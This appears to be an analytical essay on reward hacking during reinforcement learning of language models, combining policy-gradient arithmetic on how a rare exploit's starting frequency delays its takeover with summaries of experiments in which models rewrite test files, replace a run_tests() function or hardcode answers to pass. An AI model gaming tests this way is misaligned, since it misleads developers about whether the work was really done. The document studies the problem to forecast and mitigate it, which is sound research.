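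The plain policy gradient, which REINFORCE estimates from samples, changes x in proportion to the slope of the average reward. The average reward is pg plus a constant, and a small change in x changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Each update is therefore

Δx = ηg × p(1 − p)

For a one-in-a-billion exploit, this is about a billionth of the earlier step. The natural gradient removes the difference by dividing the slope by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's behaviour responds to x. Here the Fisher information is also p(1 − p), so the step is ηg again.

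The factor p comes from sampling. If we measure rewards relative to the current average, one attempt that uses a rare exploit raises x by almost ηg, while an honest attempt barely changes it. The tally therefore still works if we count attempts that use the exploit instead of exploitable episodes. In the coding example, 60 such attempts at half a bit each still add up to 30 bits, but the model needs about a billion flawed tests before it first tries the exploit.

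To find the crossover under the plain policy gradient, we add up the updates needed for each small rise in x, from −D ln 2 to zero. Since 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 2 + e^x + e^(−x), the total is

n* = (2^D − 2^(−D) + 2D ln 2) / (ηg)

For large D this is about 2^D/(ηg), whereas the tally gives D ln 2/(ηg).

GRPO falls in between, at least in theory. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares it with RLOO, which scores each attempt against the average of the others. With pass/fail rewards, RLOO weights a prompt by p(1 − p), where p is now the success rate. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so its weight is √(p(1 − p)). If the exploit is the only way to pass, p is its frequency, and the crossover comes after 2(2^(D/2) − 2^(−D/2))/η updates.

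The table shows the updates needed on flawed tests when the full step is half a bit.

| Prior deficit | Full step every time | Step × √(p(1 − p)) | Step × p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 10 | 32 | 112 |
| 10 bits | 20 | 184 | 3,000 |
| 20 bits | 40 | 5,900 | 3 million |
| 30 bits | 60 | 189,000 | 3.1 billion |

The square-root column assumes that each group is large enough to contain the exploit at its true frequency. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that real groups add sampling noise. Most groups of 16 won't contain an exploit much rarer than one in 16, so they don't reinforce it. When a group does contain it, the exploit gets the normalised score of √15 calculated earlier, so the average update is about √15 × p. That is nearly four times the plain policy gradient's factor but still proportional to p, so the crossover scales with 2^D as before.

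According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO optimises an increasing function of the probability of success. GRPO's normalisation therefore changes how fast training moves at each success rate, but a higher success rate still counts as better.

### A small prior becomes a long delay

Making the exploit a thousand times less likely at the start delayed the crossover by 33% in the tally, but delays it a thousandfold under the plain policy gradient. Halving the number of flawed tests still only doubles the wait. An error of 10 bits in D now makes the forecast wrong by a factor of about a thousand, so a rough estimate of D is no longer good enough.

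The exploit is also harder to notice in advance. Making up the first bit of a large deficit takes half the total time, and the second takes a quarter. Halfway to the crossover, the odds against the 30-bit exploit are still about 500 million to 1, compared with 33,000 to 1 in the tally.

A model may be able to reach a rare exploit in steps. Suppose the exploit combines two habits that each start 15 bits behind, and the first earns some reward by itself. The model can then find the two habits one after the other, each at odds of about one in 33,000, which is far easier than finding both at once at odds of about one in a billion. The two-option calculation also treats each prompt separately, although reinforcing an exploit on one task can make it more likely on others.

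### Starting frequency and time to takeover

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested how the starting frequency affects the wait. The researchers asked Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to write a story about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Each word had its own training run of 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The deficits in the table follow from the starting frequencies.

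| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Prior deficit | Steps until half of stories use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | −2.3 bits | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 3.6 bits | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 6.0 bits | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 7.7 bits | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 8.3 bits | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 9.3 bits | more than 100 |

From "forgotten" to "midnight", the wait grows by about three steps per bit, as it would in the tally. After that, the waits in the table grow much faster, although Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flattening below 1%, where an early search phase takes up most of the time. The deficit for "Tuesday" is 2.6 times that for "forgotten", and the odds against it are 53 times as long. Its wait was more than nine times as long, which is more than the tally predicts and probably far less than the plain policy gradient predicts. The square-root formula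 predicts about eight times.

Six words aren't enough to tell which formula is right, partly because the lowest frequencies are uncertain. All six percentages match whole counts out of 640 samples. If that was the sample size, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. A word that appeared only once could have a true frequency several times higher or lower than measured.

Prime Intellect concludes that exploits have "no rarity floor" and that rarity affects only how quickly they take over. This is right in principle for any exploit with a probability above zero, but the rarest word tested was only about 9 bits behind. A run that makes 128 attempts per step for 100 steps has about a 1 in 84,000 chance of producing a 30-bit exploit even once.

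Besides starting frequency, the honest task also affected how quickly the exploit spread. In other runs, the researchers rewarded the word "silver" while the model tried to follow a list of writing rules. When the model had to satisfy every rule at once, which it almost never managed, "silver" took over by step 38. When the rules were so easy that the model already got full marks, the takeover took 47 or 51 steps. When the model got partial credit and could gradually improve its score, the takeover took 58 or 77 steps. Prime Intellect attributes this to the honest task and the hidden reward competing for influence over each update, so the word spreads faster when the honest attempts all score about the same.

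The researchers tried to block the exploit by adding a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains. But the rule limited how well the model could do on the honest task, and the forbidden word spread more readily.

### Forecasting onset from other runs

*SimHack* reports a much larger set of experiments, with 325 training runs and 33 recipes, each a combination of starting model, task order and training settings. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B (about 0.6 and 4 billion parameters) on programming problems.

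In most runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the program, but didn't show the function. A model could write its own version, and the environment would accept that version's result. The researchers defined onset as the first step at which at least half the attempts used an exploit.

They found that the initial rate of cheating did not determine onset. A model that cheated more often at the start could take substantially longer to reach the halfway point, and the training recipe mattered too. This is compatible with Prime Intellect's result, where different wording changed the starting frequency while the task and training method stayed the same, whereas a change of recipe also changes how quickly the log-odds move.

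The simulator starts from each prompt's measured rates of correct, cheating and other attempts. At each step it samples attempts and updates its logit offsets according to which ones earned more than the others in their group. A cheat on one prompt can raise the cheating rate on other prompts, by an amount estimated from earlier runs. As in real training, the updates depend on which attempts happen to be sampled, so a chance early cheat can bring forward the onset of cheating.

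The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe, then used it to predict the larger model's onset under eight recipes. The simulator's median onset was off by 11.3% on average. For comparison, when they predicted the median onset of five real runs from the median of five others with the same recipe, they were off by 23.5%. Onset therefore varies a lot by chance, even when the recipe stays the same.

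The average error of 11.3% may be slightly too low, because it includes a recipe on which both methods had an error of exactly zero. That recipe was the only one with a lower learning rate, 0.00003 instead of 0.00007. The error would be zero if no run reached onset, because the researchers then recorded the last training step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%. If no run did reach onset, lowering the learning rate by a little more than half was enough to keep cheating below 50% for the whole run.

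Cheating began earlier when the model made more attempts per prompt. A group of 64 attempts is nearly four times as likely as a group of 16 to contain an exploit that appears once in 1,000 attempts. However, the researchers measured this in training steps, and a step with 64 attempts per prompt uses four times as many attempts as one with 16, so the result doesn't show that larger groups lead to cheating after fewer total attempts.

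The order of the tasks mattered too. Cheating began earlier when training started with the easiest problems than it did with many other orders. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when the model has already found the cheat. Correct programs are rare on hard problems, so they offer the cheat little competition. The researchers also used the simulator to choose four task orders that it predicted would delay cheating. In real training, cheating began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. Changing the task order can therefore nearly double the time to crossover, even if the number of flawed tasks and the exploit's starting frequency stay fixed.

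In a second environment, a rarer exploit overtook a more common one. The model could see a few example tests and earn full reward by passing only those. At first, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common and programs with hardcoded answers were much rarer, but hardcoding eventually dominated. The starting frequency of all wrong programs that passed the examples would therefore have measured mostly ordinary mistakes.

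SimHack can't forecast an exploit that nobody has seen. It needs reference runs on the same problems. When an exploit doesn't appear in the initial samples, it replaces the exploit's zero frequency with a small positive number. The researchers sampled each prompt 1,024 times in the main environment, so for a single prompt they could not tell a 15-bit deficit from a 30-bit one.

Even an accurate starting frequency may miss part of what training has changed. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with three loopholes. At successive checkpoints, they showed the model a program and asked whether it solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and what trick might explain an undeserved pass. The model's answers improved before it cheated often. Checkpoints that scored high on these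 questions but showed little visible cheating went on to cheat heavily.

Two checkpoints that use the exploit equally often can therefore be at different distances from a takeover, as Kane and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models with hidden habits. Beigi and colleagues reduced cheating by removing the activation patterns associated with these abilities, which suggests that the abilities help cause it. Learning what the tests accept also helps the model write honest programs, so ordinary reward could bring a takeover closer before the model has used the exploit much.

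### Lowering the deficit with examples

Showing the model an exploit is a more direct way past the sampling barrier. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a puzzle that required combining several numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test, so it could pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test to accept anything.

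The researchers trained eight models with GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle.

The researchers next fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including about 190 (1.2%) that cheated. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but several that had not cheated in the earlier runs began using the exploit within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles.

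We can read this as a smaller prior deficit. If fine-tuning made a model copy the exploit as often as it appeared in the examples, the deficit would be about 6.4 bits. Reinforcement learning used 32 puzzles per step with eight attempts at each, so the model would cheat in about three of the 256 attempts per step. With a deficit of 20 bits, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 steps would be only about 2%.

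Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the cheating examples, then ran the same reinforcement learning. The loophole and its reward were unchanged, but cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The examples must therefore have changed the model's starting point. They may also have determined which exploit it learned, because the 7B model fine-tuned on them nearly always rewrote the test, while the 3B model that learned to cheat unaided changed the target. This comparison is weak because the models differ.

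Examples were not enough for every model. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B cheated less than 20% of the time. These models might have kept a larger deficit or gained less from the exploit.

The researchers also fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated. More cheating examples led to an earlier onset. For Llama 3.2 3B, the final cheating rate was about 80% in all three cases, so the number of cheating examples affected only the timing, as the tally predicts for a change in D. For the two Qwen models, the 5% set also led to a lower final rate.

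Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of cheating examples matters, unlike the share of planted documents in the study by Souly and colleagues. One comparison supports this: Llama 3.2 3B cheated far more after training on 100 cheating examples in a set of 2,000 than on about 190 in a set of 15,600. The 2,000-solution sets alone can't separate the effect of share from that of number, because both rose together. Souly's planted behaviour had its own trigger phrase, while these cheats appeared in response to ordinary puzzles, so the honest examples probably reduced the cheating.

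### More complicated loopholes

A more complicated exploit should also have a larger deficit. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* by putting the correct answer in the prompts of hard mathematics problems. They either gave the answer directly or hid it in a calculation with one, two or three steps, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12.

With the direct answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct earned almost full reward within a few training steps. Each extra step in the calculation slowed learning, but in all four cases the reward ended up close to the maximum. This fits the tally's prediction that making an exploit more complex delays it without preventing it.

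This is a fairly easy test, because the model could already do simple arithmetic and the loophole was in every prompt. A longer calculation also leaves more room for mistakes, which reduces both the exploit's average reward and its starting frequency, so we can't tell from the delay how much each contributed.

### Easier tasks and runs that never switch

The prediction of delay was less accurate in an experiment from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with the same kind of loophole as in SimHack, where the model could replace the function that tested its program. They prepared three training sets of equal size. Before training, the model solved 20% of the problems in the hard set, 38% in the medium set and 49% in the easy set.

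All ten runs on the hard set ended in cheating, compared with six of the ten on the easy set, where cheating also began about 70 steps later. To check whether the other four only needed more time, Wong and colleagues continued all ten easy runs from 400 steps to 800, but the rates of cheating hardly changed.

Easier problems do reduce the reward gap because, as in *SimHack*, the exploit gains three points only where an honest attempt would fail. The average gap is 2.4 points when the model solves 20% of problems and 1.5 when it solves 49%. If the gaps stayed fixed at these sizes, by the tally the crossover would come about 57% later on the easier problems. That delay would be too short to explain the four runs that were still honest after twice the training.

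Wong and colleagues suggest that correct answers provide a competing reward signal that limits cheating. This could happen because the exploit's reward advantage shrinks as the model learns to solve more problems, leaving fewer failed attempts for the exploit to improve on. Suppose the first training step raises the exploit's log-odds by half a bit, and the gain falls by 2% with each step. Even an endless run would add only 25 bits, so an exploit that started 30 bits behind would always remain less likely than the alternative.

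The sampling barrier could have the same result. Rewarding correct programs makes other behaviour less common, possibly including an exploit the model has barely tried. The extra 400 steps, at 256 attempts each, provided about 102,000 attempts. An exploit that had become rarer than one in 102,000 would probably not appear, even if it would still have earned more reward on the unsolved problems.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model, which Wong and colleagues used, could also limit the exploit's odds. But a fixed limit alone would not explain why six runs switched and four did not. It looks more like the exploit had to spread before the model became good at the honest task, and whether it did depended on chance.

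Ten runs per set is a small sample. If difficulty made no difference, the four honest runs out of 20 would all be in the easy set about 4% of the time. The later onset is stronger evidence that difficulty matters, and Wong and colleagues saw the same pattern when they penalised suspected cheating. The four honest runs stayed honest for another 400 steps, but they might not do so indefinitely.

Making tasks easier may not prevent every exploit. In Prime Intellect's experiment, "silver" spread faster when the writing task was so easy that the model already had full marks. The hidden word earned extra reward even in a perfect answer, so using it still scored higher than doing the task honestly. Replacing the test function, by contrast, earns no extra reward once the program is correct.

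Researchers could separate the two main explanations for the honest runs by adding a few cheating examples at step 400 and then continuing with reinforcement learning. If cheating spread, the model had probably stopped sampling an exploit that would still have earned more reward. If cheating died out, the reward gap had probably become too small.
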